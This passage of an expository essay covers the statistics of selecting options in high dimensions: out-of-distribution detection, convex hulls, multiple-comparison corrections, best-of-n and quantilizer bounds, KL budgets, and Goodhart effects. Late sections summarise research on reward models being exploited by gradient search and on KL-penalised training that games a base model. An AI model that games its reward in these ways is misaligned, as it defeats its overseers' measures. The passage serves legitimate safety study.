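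The test failed on other data. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the photographs of animals and vehicles had almost the same range of total surprisal as the faces, although they look obviously different. The test statistic was even smaller for these photographs than for new faces, so no threshold could separate them. With a different model, trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1 percent of batches of 25 letter images, no more often than it flagged clothing.

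### Why every detector needs an assumption

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that this kind of failure cannot be eliminated in general. A detector reduces each input to a score, and except in degenerate cases where the score identifies the input completely, different inputs can share a score. One can then construct a foreign source of data whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the familiar data, and the detector can only guess which source an input came from.

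Their example takes points from a two-dimensional bell curve and moves each one onto a single diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The round cloud collapses into a line, but the densities have the same distribution as before, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can detect the change. The proof holds even if the detector has a perfect description of the familiar data. The detector's designers can guarantee better-than-chance results only if they assume something about which departures matter.

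Zhang and colleagues also question whether the typical set deserves its special status. If we replace one sequence with 75 heads in the bent coin's typical set with the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size and has a slightly *higher* total probability. The typical set is therefore not the only small set that contains nearly all the probability. The geometry of the shell still holds, but the swap raises the question of why a hundred heads looks so suspicious. A plausible answer is that a sequence looks suspicious when we can think of what might have gone wrong. A two-headed coin would produce a hundred heads every time, but no comparable explanation comes to mind for one particular jumble of 75 heads and 25 tails.

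They attribute the strange densities to slight errors in the models. Suppose there are a million equally likely photographs, and 10,000 pictures of house numbers that should have zero probability. A model that moves 1 percent of its probability onto the house numbers makes each of them more probable than each photograph. Its average surprisal on the photographs rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. If there were only 100 pictures of house numbers, moving 0.01 percent would be enough, and the model would almost never produce one. On this view, the typicality test works on some images because it happens to correct for a common error.

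A later result on tabular data fits this explanation. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found that the typicality test did worse than a plain density test on every aggregate measure. Foreign data seldom receive unexpectedly high densities in tables, so the test has little to correct. The result doesn't settle the matter, though, because tables also tend to have far fewer dimensions than images, and the typical set and the region of highest density overlap more when there are few dimensions.

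### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need to choose dimensions. The paper measures how far new images lie from the training images in the features learned by each of four image classifiers. Detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when examples of the foreign images were used to select the features that best separated them from the familiar ones. But the features that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse for others, so choosing them required knowing in advance which collection the new images would come from. Larger models helped only partly. On a difficult pair of image collections, even the largest had an error of more than 5 percent that no choice among its features could remove.

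Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic. They compared a simple Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate test of typicality on 59 combinations of model and task, using features from large models pretrained on images or text. Both methods improved as the features improved, and the gap between them almost disappeared. They also tested how well the methods could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories. With the strongest image model, the typicality test gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one 94.3 percent of the time. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues had flagged only about 20 percent of batches on the same pair of collections, with the roles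 reversed, even with 150 images in each batch.

These results are compatible. Training on a vast range of images in effect chose the dimensions, because the model learned features that separate frogs from faces and ignores much of the variation between pixels that previously hid such differences. This works when the departures that matter resemble distinctions the model has learned, but it can fail when they don't, as it did with Li and colleagues' difficult pair.

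Another approach looks at more than the total. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, convert each image into coordinates that should behave like independent draws from one bell curve if the image is familiar. They check whether the coordinates as a group follow that curve and whether neighbouring ones are related. These checks would detect the point whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and they outperformed the typicality test on the paper's image comparisons. But they would not find the gas line. Among 10,000 measurements, a single value of 16 raises their measure of non-normality by only about 0.01, and the measure must reach about 2.5 to reject normality at the 5 percent level. *LACToS* (2026) instead applies typicality to small regions of an image, to find anomalies that occupy only part of it.

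Some researchers now use atypicality as a sign of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a filter for language models that learns only from safe text and flags whatever deviates from it. They represented 10,000 safe texts as points with 1,024 dimensions and found that the points formed a thin shell, with distances close to the theoretical values for a bell curve. Their filter compares each new text with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones. While catching 95 percent of the messages in an offensive collection, it wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe texts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best existing method.

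The filter assumes that harmful text differs from safe text in the features it measures, and Zhang and colleagues showed that this kind of assumption is necessary. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on a model must depart from natural language in order to work. The benchmark results support this for the kinds of text tested, but the safe test examples came from the same sources as the safe training examples, and the harmful ones came from elsewhere, so part of the filter's success may come from recognising a text's source. The filter also reduced wrongful refusals by 75 percent, compared with traditional methods, on a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A harmful request that resembled everyday requests in all the measured features would still pass as typical.

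## Dimensions named before and after seeing the point

When people check an option for unusual features, it matters whether they choose which dimensions to look at before or after seeing the option. Suppose the factory's safety manager lists "gas pressure" before the contest, and the winning plan turns out to have very high gas pressure. An engineer then reads the whole plan and remarks on its short chimney. Both report an extreme value on one dimension, but the engineer picked the chimney *because* it was extreme, and would have picked whatever stood out in a different plan.

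### The direction that points at the plan

If a random plan has 10,000 independent bell-curve measurements, each rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its most extreme measurement is typically about 4 standard deviations from the average. The engineers can find much larger deviations by combining measurements into an index, which is a weighted sum, as a bank combines income and debts into a credit score. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the index's values across random plans follow the same bell curve as each measurement, so the index is also a dimension. Geometrically, each index is a direction in the space of plans.

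Now suppose the engineers weight each measurement in proportion to the plan's own deviation on it. The index then points from the average straight at the plan, and the plan's value on it is its whole distance from the average, which is about √10,000, or 100. Cruder indexes also give large values:

| How the engineers choose the dimension | Typical deviation of a random plan |
|---|---|
| One measurement named in advance | 0.7 |
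| The most extreme of the 10,000 measurements | 4 |
| The 100 most extreme measurements, equally weighted, with signs chosen to fit | 29 |
| All 10,000 measurements, equally weighted, with signs chosen to fit | 80 |
| The direction pointing at the plan | 100 |

A random plan has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ of scoring 100 standard deviations above average on a dimension fixed in advance. Yet every random plan scores that high on the index built from the plan itself.

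The other plans look ordinary on this index, and about 95 percent of them lie within two standard deviations of the average. The engineers built the index without looking at those plans, so for those plans it is as if the index had been fixed in advance. Gorban and Tyukin (2018) describe the geometry behind this in *Blessing of dimensionality*. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With n dimensions, the probability that the cosine of the angle between them is at least ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is less than eight in a million, so the angle is nearly always between 87 and 93 degrees.

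### Every point is the best at something

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. If the points are pins in a board, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. A pin at a corner of the band is farther out in some direction than every other pin. When many pins are scattered evenly over a round board, only a small fraction are at corners. With 2.7 million pins, about 470 are at corners.

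In 100 dimensions, the result is completely different. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that if 2.7 million points are drawn evenly from a 100-dimensional ball, then with probability above 99 percent *all* of them are corners of their convex hull. The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow for a ball of radius 1 and a smaller ball of radius r = 0.71 (exactly 1/√2) with the same centre:

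1. Nearly all the volume of the large ball is near its surface. The smaller ball contains a share r¹⁰⁰ of it, or 2⁻⁵⁰, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A random point therefore almost certainly lies outside the smaller ball.
2. Draw a line from the centre through such a point, and slice the large ball at right angles to the line, at distance r from the centre. The point lies in the cap that this cuts off. The cap fits inside half of a ball of radius √(1 − r²), which is again 0.71, so any other random point falls in the cap with probability at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A point alone in its cap is farther out along its own line than every other point, and so is a corner.
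3. Add up the chances of failure. With 2.7 million points there are 2.7 million chances for a point to lie too near the centre, and about 7.3 × 10¹² chances for one point to fall in another's cap. The total is about 0.3 percent.

A corner is the unique highest scorer on some *linear objective*, a weighted sum of the measurements, so each of the 2.7 million points is the single best option for some objective. A similar calculation for bell curves shows that with 60 independent measurements, there is a more than 99 percent chance that all 10,000 factory plans are corners. If they are, even the plan the director picked at random, which had mediocre output, is the best of the 10,000 by some weighted sum.

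So the engineers can't infer anything about how someone chose a plan just because it is optimal for *something*. But they can infer a great deal if it is optimal for output, because the company named output in advance and only one plan in 10,000 comes first on it.

The theorem depends on the number of dimensions and the shape of the distribution. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) reports a sharper result for the ball. Point A can lie farther out than point B in B's own direction from the centre only if B is inside a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to A. In n dimensions, that smaller ball takes up at most 2⁻ⁿ of the whole ball's volume. The guarantee then covers 1.6 × 10¹⁴ points in 100 dimensions and 4.7 million in 50, but only four in ten dimensions. It also requires that the distribution has no heavy tails and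 doesn't concentrate much of its probability in a small region. Measurements that repeat each other don't count as extra dimensions, so if all the plans lie along a single line, only the two at the ends are corners.

Gorban and Tyukin wanted to use the theorem to repair AI systems. When a system makes a mistake, an engineer can use the direction pointing at that case to separate it from the cases the system handles correctly, then override the response without retraining. A direction found after the mistake is enough, because the engineer only needs to recognise one known case. Grechuk and colleagues note that because cases are so easy to separate, such systems are also vulnerable to attack.

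### New images outside the old ones

Whether we should worry that a plan lies outside the range of everything seen before depends on how often ordinary new cases do too. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a machine learning model *interpolates* when a new input falls inside the convex hull of its training data and *extrapolates* when it falls outside. They argue that interpolation almost never happens with more than 100 dimensions.

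Their theoretical argument cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the threshold would be about 10¹³ points.

That threshold is far too low. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the hull begins to fill the ball only when N is roughly d^(d/2). If N = (d/2x)^(d/2) for a fixed number x, the hull's expected share of the volume approaches e^(−x) as d grows. Using this formula as an approximation, a new point in 100 dimensions has an even chance of falling inside the hull only after about 10⁹³ earlier points. A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies instead to Gorban and Tyukin's question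 of how many points one can draw before some of them stop being corners. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

They also tested real images. They ran three image collections through a network trained on one of them, ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
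|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With random projections of the images instead of the trained network's features, the share fell from 81–89 percent at ten dimensions to 0–22 percent at thirty, even though ImageNet had a million training images.

In simulations, the chance that a point fell inside the hull depended on the dimension of the smallest *flat* subspace containing the data. For points in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the chance was the same however large the surrounding space was. But points along a single curve that wound through many dimensions behaved like high-dimensional data, although one number is enough to locate a point on the curve.

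If an image is outside the hull, some index gives it a higher value than every training image. Nearly all ordinary test images have such an index, even though they come from the same source as the training images. So a new factory plan can be unprecedented in this sense and still be quite ordinary.

How far an image lies outside the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of the training images. But even the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about 3,500 units from the hull, which was 13,621 units across, and two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Random points would lie much farther out, so the distance shows that the test images are related to the training images.

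Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the claim that networks extrapolate. He used a second network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 neurons to a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep almost all of the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull. Being inside had no obvious relation to a model's accuracy, but closeness to training images did predict whether the model would classify an image correctly.

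Yousefzadeh had found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull even in a network layer with only 64 dimensions, and found no sign of a simpler space in which they would be inside. Both findings can be right, because the compression can straighten a curved surface and so change which points are inside. Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a position on a line. A position between two training examples is inside their hull on the line, but it falls off the straight segment joining the examples when plotted by the two neurons' activity. So whether a point is inside the hull depends partly on how someone chose to describe it.

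### Correcting for many comparisons

The engineers can allow for the number of things they look at. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of flagging an ordinary plan. If they examine d measurements, they can give each a 5/d percent chance of a false alarm, so that the separate chances add up to 5 percent. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. For bell curves it gives these cutoffs:

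| What the engineers examine | Cutoff in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 measurement | 1.96 |
| 20 measurements | 3.02 |
| 100 measurements | 3.48 |
| 1,000 measurements | 4.06 |
| 10,000 measurements | 4.56 |
| Every weighted combination of 1,000 independent measurements | 32.8 |

The last row needs a different calculation because there are infinitely many combinations. Its cutoff is the distance from the average that only 5 percent of random plans exceed.

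The winning plan's cooling water use was 270 cubic metres, 2.3 standard deviations above average. If the engineers had named water use in advance and looked at nothing else, this would be mildly surprising, since only about 2 percent of plans are that far from average in either direction. If they noticed it while looking through a hundred measurements, it means very little, because they should expect about two deviations of that size in any plan.

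The correction also works for related measurements, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the hundred measurements were the same water use recorded in different units, a cutoff of 1.96 would be enough instead of 3.48. The correction also makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose a fault raises one measurement by three standard deviations. Engineers who named that measurement in advance will catch the fault about 85 percent of the time, but if they have to correct for a thousand measurements, they will catch it on that measurement only about 15 percent of the time.

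The hardest part is knowing what value to use for d, because it should count everything that would have caught the observer's attention, and nobody writes down that list. An engineer who reports a short chimney examined one chimney, but would also have reported a tall one, a crooked wall or a canteen with no windows.

### Improbable facts and facts that need explaining

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking which improbable facts call for an explanation. In *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, Baras (2019) compares two dice, each rolled ten times. One gives 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has about a 1 in 60 million chance, but only the second makes people suspect that the die is unfair. Baras's *Introducing an idea* gives the exact arrangement of the grains in a sandbox as another improbable fact that doesn't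 call for an explanation.

In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich suggested that a fact is surprising if it substantially lowers the probability of the assumptions that made it look improbable. This can happen when another explanation, implausible at first, would have made the fact likely. A loaded die would explain the fives, and a two-headed coin would explain a hundred heads, but no such explanation comes to mind for 1642346124.

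Suppose one die in 100,000 is loaded so that it always lands on five. Ten fives in a row are about 60 million times more likely with a loaded die than with a fair one, so after seeing them, the odds are about 600 to 1 that the die is loaded. A die rigged to produce exactly 1642346124 would fit the first sequence just as well. But before the rolls there was no more reason to expect that rigging than any other, so it gets only a tiny share of the initial probability that the die was rigged for *some* sequence. If 60 million sequences share that probability equally, the rigging's 60-million-fold advantage over a fair die only cancels the division, and the probability that the die is rigged stays where it was. The correction for many comparisons is similar in that it divides 5 percent among a thousand measurements.

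Baras finds two accounts in Horwich. Under the first, which the philosopher Roger White adopted in 2000, a fact calls for explanation if it undermines background beliefs. Under the second, it calls for explanation if some competing hypothesis would make it probable. A fact might meet the first condition but not the second, for example by undermining the belief that a die is fair before anyone has thought of an alternative.

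Baras rejects both accounts. He argues that the first gets the order wrong. We doubt that the die is fair *because* ten fives seem to need an explanation, so the doubt cannot be what makes them need one. His main objection to the second is that a competing hypothesis is always available. We could imagine that a magician controls the die and likes the pattern 3535353535, which seems to call for explanation, but we could equally imagine one who likes 1642346124. A defender of the account must therefore say which hypotheses count. If a hypothesis needs a reasonable initial probability to count, we can already work out what to believe using ordinary probability theory, and the idea of "calling for explanation" adds nothing. If it only needs to come readily to mind, then even a demon hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could be a reason to think that a random sequence has a special explanation.

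In his 2022 book *Calling for Explanation*, Baras concludes that we should drop the idea that some facts call for explanation, and rely on probability and past experience. For example, he thinks we suspect a coin that alternates perfectly between heads and tails because natural constraints and human interference have often produced simple patterns. Bhogal (2024), in a review also titled *Calling for Explanation*, is not convinced. He thinks every simple pattern of coin tosses he has seen was due to chance, so his own experience with coins seems to point the other way. He also suspects that the argument is circular, because scientists may have judged that past patterns had causes partly by treating patterns as things that need explaining. Finally, he raises a case that Baras himself finds difficult, in which physicists find a beautiful poem inscribed on every subatomic particle. Nobody would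 have relevant experience or sensible initial probabilities, but the discovery would still need an explanation.

The dispute does not affect the calculation for the loaded die, but it matters in practice when no one can name a plausible rival explanation. If every pipe in the winning plan were a prime number of centimetres long, for example, the engineers would be right to investigate even if they could not say what they suspected.

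### Unbreathable air and a short chimney

Suppose the safety manager's list also includes breathable air, and the winning plan's ventilation would leave so little oxygen in the furnace hall that workers would faint. The engineers should not discount this harm just because they also measured 10,000 other things. At most, they should adjust for the number of harms on the manager's list. With 20 harms, the cutoff is 3.02 standard deviations, however many other things they measure.

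The engineers don't need any cutoff to reject the plan, though. Air without enough oxygen harms people, and it would do so even if every plan had it. The correction for many comparisons helps them judge whether the oddity needs a cause beyond chance. The same distinction applies to a harm that nobody listed beforehand. If they notice only afterwards that the corridor is too narrow for an evacuation, they should widen it, but they should be slow to conclude that the contest favours narrow corridors.

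The short chimney should be fully discounted as evidence, because it harms nobody, the engineers found it by looking for anything odd, and no plausible hypothesis predicted it. The eleven-month stock of spare parts is a little different, because a large stock prevents stoppages and an engineer could have predicted before the contest that high-output plans would have one. The stock is therefore some evidence that selecting for output affects spare parts, but it is not evidence of danger.

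The engineers can also test an oddity that they noticed only after seeing the winning plan. They write down "spare parts", ask the system for 10,000 new plans, and look at the new winner. If it also has an extreme stock of spare parts, they don't have to discount that for everything else they might have noticed, because they named the dimension in advance. They can do the same with the index that pointed at the first winner. The first winner was about 100 standard deviations from the average on that index, but the new one will probably be within two if the index only captured the first plan's random quirks.

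## What selection does to dimensions it does not score

Selection changes the distribution of an unscored dimension only if that dimension and the score are statistically dependent. Suppose canteen size is independent of output. Picking the plan with the highest output is then the same as picking a canteen size at random. If a hundred dimensions are jointly independent of output, the winner's values on all of them have the same distribution as a random plan's. With a 5 percent cutoff, the winner has five atypical values on average, just like the director's random plan. Choosing from a billion plans instead of 10,000 would not raise that average.

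### A correlated dimension

Now suppose that output is related to the injury rate. Call output S and injuries Y, and rescale both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that they are *jointly normal*, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. If their correlation is ρ, we can write

Y = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z follows a bell curve of its own and is independent of S. Z stands for everything that affects injuries but not output. Selection raises S and leaves Z alone, so the winner's average value on Y is ρ times its average score.

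The highest of 10,000 values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of output is 3,000 bottles, the winning plan's output of 51,500 bottles is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, close to the expected value. Its cooling water use is 2.3 standard deviations above average. We would expect this if water use and output had a correlation of 0.6, but we can't establish that correlation from one plan.

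The next table gives the chance that the winner is more than three standard deviations above average on the unscored dimension:

| Options compared | Winner's average score | Chance if ρ = 0 | Chance if ρ = 0.1 | Chance if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.135% | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.135% | 0.43% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.135% | 0.58% | 26% |

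If injury rate has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, choosing the highest-scoring of a million options raises the expected injury rate by only half a standard deviation, and most winners look ordinary. Even so, the chance of an injury rate at least three standard deviations above average is about four times the original one in 740. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to about one in four.

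The sign of the correlation matters as much as its size. If ρ is −0.5, the best of a million has less than one chance in a billion of being at least three standard deviations above average on injuries, and about one in four of being at least that far below. Such a low value is good for injuries but would be dangerous for oxygen in the furnace hall.

### At most n times as likely

A more general limit holds without the table's assumption of a bell curve. Suppose a random plan has probability *p* of leaking gas, and the company picks the best of *n* plans by any score. The chosen plan can leak only if at least one of the *n* plans does, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances, *np*. Picking the best of *n* therefore makes a leak, or any other event, at most *n* times as likely.

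*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula that leads to the same limit. Suppose no two options have the same score. Let F be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than a given option, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. The chance of drawing that option is then F − G, and the chance that it wins among n draws is Fⁿ − Gⁿ. This equals F − G multiplied by Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹. That sum has n terms, none above 1, so selection makes the option at most n times as likely.

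Selection comes close to the limit of np when leaking plans outscore all the others and are so rare that the n plans seldom include two of them. The winner then leaks whenever any of the n plans does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or nearly np if np is small. For example, if one plan in a billion leaks, the best of a million leaks with a probability of at most one in a thousand. If one plan in 10,000 leaks, the limit for the best of 10,000 is 100 percent, which rules nothing out, while the true maximum is 63 percent.

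In less extreme cases, selection raises the probability of harm by much less than the limit. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from a million plans makes a very high injury rate about 190 times as likely, while the limit is a million times. The limit is still useful because it holds even if the score rewards exactly the wrong thing. But to use it, the engineers need to know how rare the harm is among ordinary plans, which is hard to establish for a one-in-a-billion event.

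### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection method with this kind of guarantee, called a *quantilizer*, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. Options in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely to be picked, and the others are never picked. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution when the quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent, and at most a hundred times when it picks from the top 1 percent. With q = 1/n, the guarantee is the same as for the best of n.

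Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a method made some option more than 1/q times as likely as before, the guarantee would fail if the unknown cost fell entirely on that option. A method whose guarantee holds for every possible cost must therefore keep every option within this limit, and it scores highest by giving the best options as much probability as the limit allows.

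A quantilizer scores only slightly higher than the best of n samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth averages 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* also says that taking the best of n samples is simpler and almost as good.

The guarantee has weak points, some of which MIRI acknowledges. It limits risk only relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary actions already carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, a hundredfold limit still allows disaster to become certain. It also assumes that the effects missing from the score are all costs. *When to use quantilization* considers the case where they can also be benefits, with no limit on the size of either. Ordinary actions might then do great harm and great good that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could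 make the harm ten times as likely and lose the good, so only imitating the base distribution (q = 1) remains safe. According to the essay, even when the missing effects are all costs, quantilizing makes sense only if some fairly common actions score much better than average. If all actions score about the same, there is nothing to gain by departing from the base distribution.

### The information budget

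The n-fold limit applies to one event at a time. To find out how much selection can change a thousand dimensions together, we can use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of options. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the options that selection picks. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

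For the best of n, we can work it out from the winner's rank. Let *u* be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given option. For a random option, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner, the density of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹), so it equals

ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of a million this is 12.8 nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose the options are the two sides of a fair coin, and heads scores higher. However many tosses there are, selection can at most make heads certain, which takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper limit to continuous options and gave conditions under which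 it is exact.

Shifting a whole bell curve by *m* standard deviations takes m²/2 nats of KL divergence. Mroueh uses a standard inequality which implies that no other way of moving the average that far takes fewer nats, so the average can shift by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For the best of a million, this limit is 5.1 standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the square root to work by Russo and Zou in 2016 on selection bias, which arises when analysts choose what to report after looking at the data.

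If the dimensions are independent in the base distribution, their shifts have to share this limit. To see why, combine them into the index that points along the total shift, just as the engineers built an index that pointed at one plan. The index follows the same bell curve as each dimension, so it can't move by more than √(2 × KL) either. But its shift is √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m_d²), where the m's are the shifts on the separate dimensions. The squares of the separate shifts therefore add up to at most 2 × KL. If the dimensions share the budget equally, the largest average shifts are:

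| Independent dimensions sharing the budget | Shift on each, best of 10,000 | Shift on each, best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Selection can nearly reach these limits. If output were an equally weighted sum of a thousand independent bell-curve dimensions, picking the best of a million candidates would shift each dimension by an average of 0.154 standard deviations.

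Russell claims that optimizers often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The budget limits how far selection alone can do this. When the best of a million randomly drawn plans is chosen, at most two independent dimensions can have average shifts of three standard deviations. Choosing among random plans therefore can't drive a large number of independent variables to extremes, whatever the score. If Russell's claim holds for many variables at once, either the variables must be closely related or the optimizer must do something more powerful than pick from a sample.

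Small shifts can still be harmful. Suppose the thousand dimensions are the amounts of different toxic dusts that workers breathe in. If each amount rises by 0.154 standard deviations, the number of dusts more than three standard deviations above average rises only from about 1.4 to 2.2. But the total amount of dust rises by 4.9 of its own standard deviations, which is dangerous if illness depends on the total.

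The limit on shifts also fails for dimensions with heavy tails. Suppose the loss from fire exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The average loss is 2, but the largest loss among a million plans averages about 1,800. If the highest-scoring plan happened to be the one with the largest loss, selection would raise the average loss from 2 to about 1,800 with the same 12.8 nats.

### Many steps and gradients

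Both limits can look reassuring when a company draws complete plans and picks one, but they grow very quickly when a planner selects at each step.

Suppose a planner designs the factory in 20 stages, drafts ten versions of each stage and keeps the best. It writes only 200 drafts, but each stage can make a feature up to ten times as likely, so a particular combination of features can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Selection can add up to 1.4 nats of information per stage, or 28 in all, which allows a shift of up to 7.5 standard deviations. If the planner instead drafted 200 complete plans and kept the best, the limits would be 200 times and 2.9 standard deviations.

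Much of this extra room is real. If output is the sum of 20 independent, equally important contributions, the planner reaches an output 6.9 standard deviations above average, and the company would have to draw nearly 200 billion complete plans to match it. With a thousand stages, the limits rise to a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 53 standard deviations.

The effect on safety depends on the kind of harm. If the total harm is the sum of the harms at each stage, and the stages don't affect each other, the expected total is still at most ten times as high as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps using a related assumption, treating the unknown harm as a penalty that accumulates over the steps. The factor of 10²⁰ matters for harms that arise from a combination of choices at different stages. For example, each of 20 workshops might store an amount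 of solvent that is safe alone, but the 20 stores together could destroy the building.

Many AI systems follow *gradients* during training instead of sampling. They compute which small change would raise the score fastest, make it, and repeat. This process has no n to put into the formulas. A few hundred small changes could take a plan 20 standard deviations above average. Finding such a plan by random drawing would take about 10⁸⁸ attempts, and a limit of 10⁸⁸ times the base rate rules out hardly anything.

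*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a gradient-guided search for texts that score highly on a *reward model*, a model trained to predict how people would rate a text. The highest-scoring text the search found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. That averages about −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what you would get by picking every token at random from a vocabulary of 24,000. The text was far outside ordinary language, although its reward was not very high.

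Developers often train language models with a penalty on the KL divergence from a *base model*, which has learned to predict human text. The penalty is meant to stop the trained model from doing things people wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that it can be too loose even when the permitted divergence is small. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good predictor can't rule out many behaviours that people would never choose. If it gives one of them a probability of one in a thousand, switching to that behaviour adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an idealized predictor, once something unprecedented happens, some policy with a nearly maximal score has only a small divergence from the predictor. This divergence is smaller when the goal and the unprecedented event are simpler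 to describe.

More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. The proof concerns an ideal that no real model reaches, but when Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty, it did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

### When the score contains errors

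The unscored dimensions so far, such as injuries, are ones the company never meant to score. But the quality people want can also be unscored, if the score only estimates it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Several recent papers have worked out when this is true.

The damage from selecting by an inaccurate score depends on how the score's errors vary across options. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a score that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no damage.

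Kwa and colleagues write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it. If X has a heavy tail and V a lighter one, stronger selection eventually stops helping. As the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the options that reach it returns to the average for random options. This happens because a very high score is then far more likely to come from a very large error than from a very large true value, so it gives almost no information about V. If the error has a very light tail, like that of a bell curve, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit along with the score. If both follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero, options with a score of 10 have an average true value of 5.

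When the error is heavy-tailed, selection is wasted effort, but the selected options are still no worse on average than random ones. Error that is independent of true value can never make them worse, because an option with a higher true value needs less luck to reach whatever score the company requires.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for true values that lie between fixed limits. With bell-curve errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as the number of options grows. With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavier tails it rises and then falls back towards the average. In simulations with up to 512 options, this fall appeared in every test with very heavy tails, but not with tails only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, because it would have needed far more options. *Inference-Time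 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, under general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or reverses direction once.

### Tests on reward models

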